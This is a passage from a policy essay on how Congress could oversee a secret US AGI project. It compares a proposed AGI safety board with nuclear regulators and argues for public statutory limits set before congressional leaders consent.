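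The proposal compares the board with two nuclear regulators. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board has up to five members, at most three of them from one party, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. The Energy Department must answer its recommendations but can reject them. The AGI board would more closely resemble the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can make binding rules. Because the AGI board's members would be executive officials acting under a statute, *Chadha* would not block them as it would block eight members of Congress. But a president might replace them. Donald Trump fired one of the nuclear commissioners in June 2025, and if a president could dismiss the AGI board's members in the same way, the board would have much less power than its statute suggested.

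Even a secure board would cover only part of the example. It would have real power over the October decision, and could block the finished system's release in June if it thought the system unsafe. But Hastings-Woodhouse would confine the board as far as possible to technical safety and leave strategic uses to others, partly to keep it from becoming too powerful. A perfectly controllable system that helped a president entrench himself in office might pass every test. Engineering expertise can't settle whether the government should have such a system at all, and the experts would have no better mandate than the eight to decide.

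Eight members could consent to a secret national AGI project only if a public law had set limits beforehand. Congress could specify whether the government may build AGI, which agency may run the project, how long it may last before members vote again, and what the system may never do, such as help a candidate or monitor Americans without a court order. It could assign the eight, or preferably the full committees and their specialists, to check that officials stay within those limits. Their agreement to a secret step would then carry some weight, because they would be applying terms that Congress had debated publicly. Anything beyond those terms would need a new law, no matter how many leaders had agreed to it.

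Such a law would give China little information that the USCC has not already published, which weakens the natural objection that it would alert China. Congress could also pass the law before any project existed, so that its passage would not reveal whether or when a president had started one.
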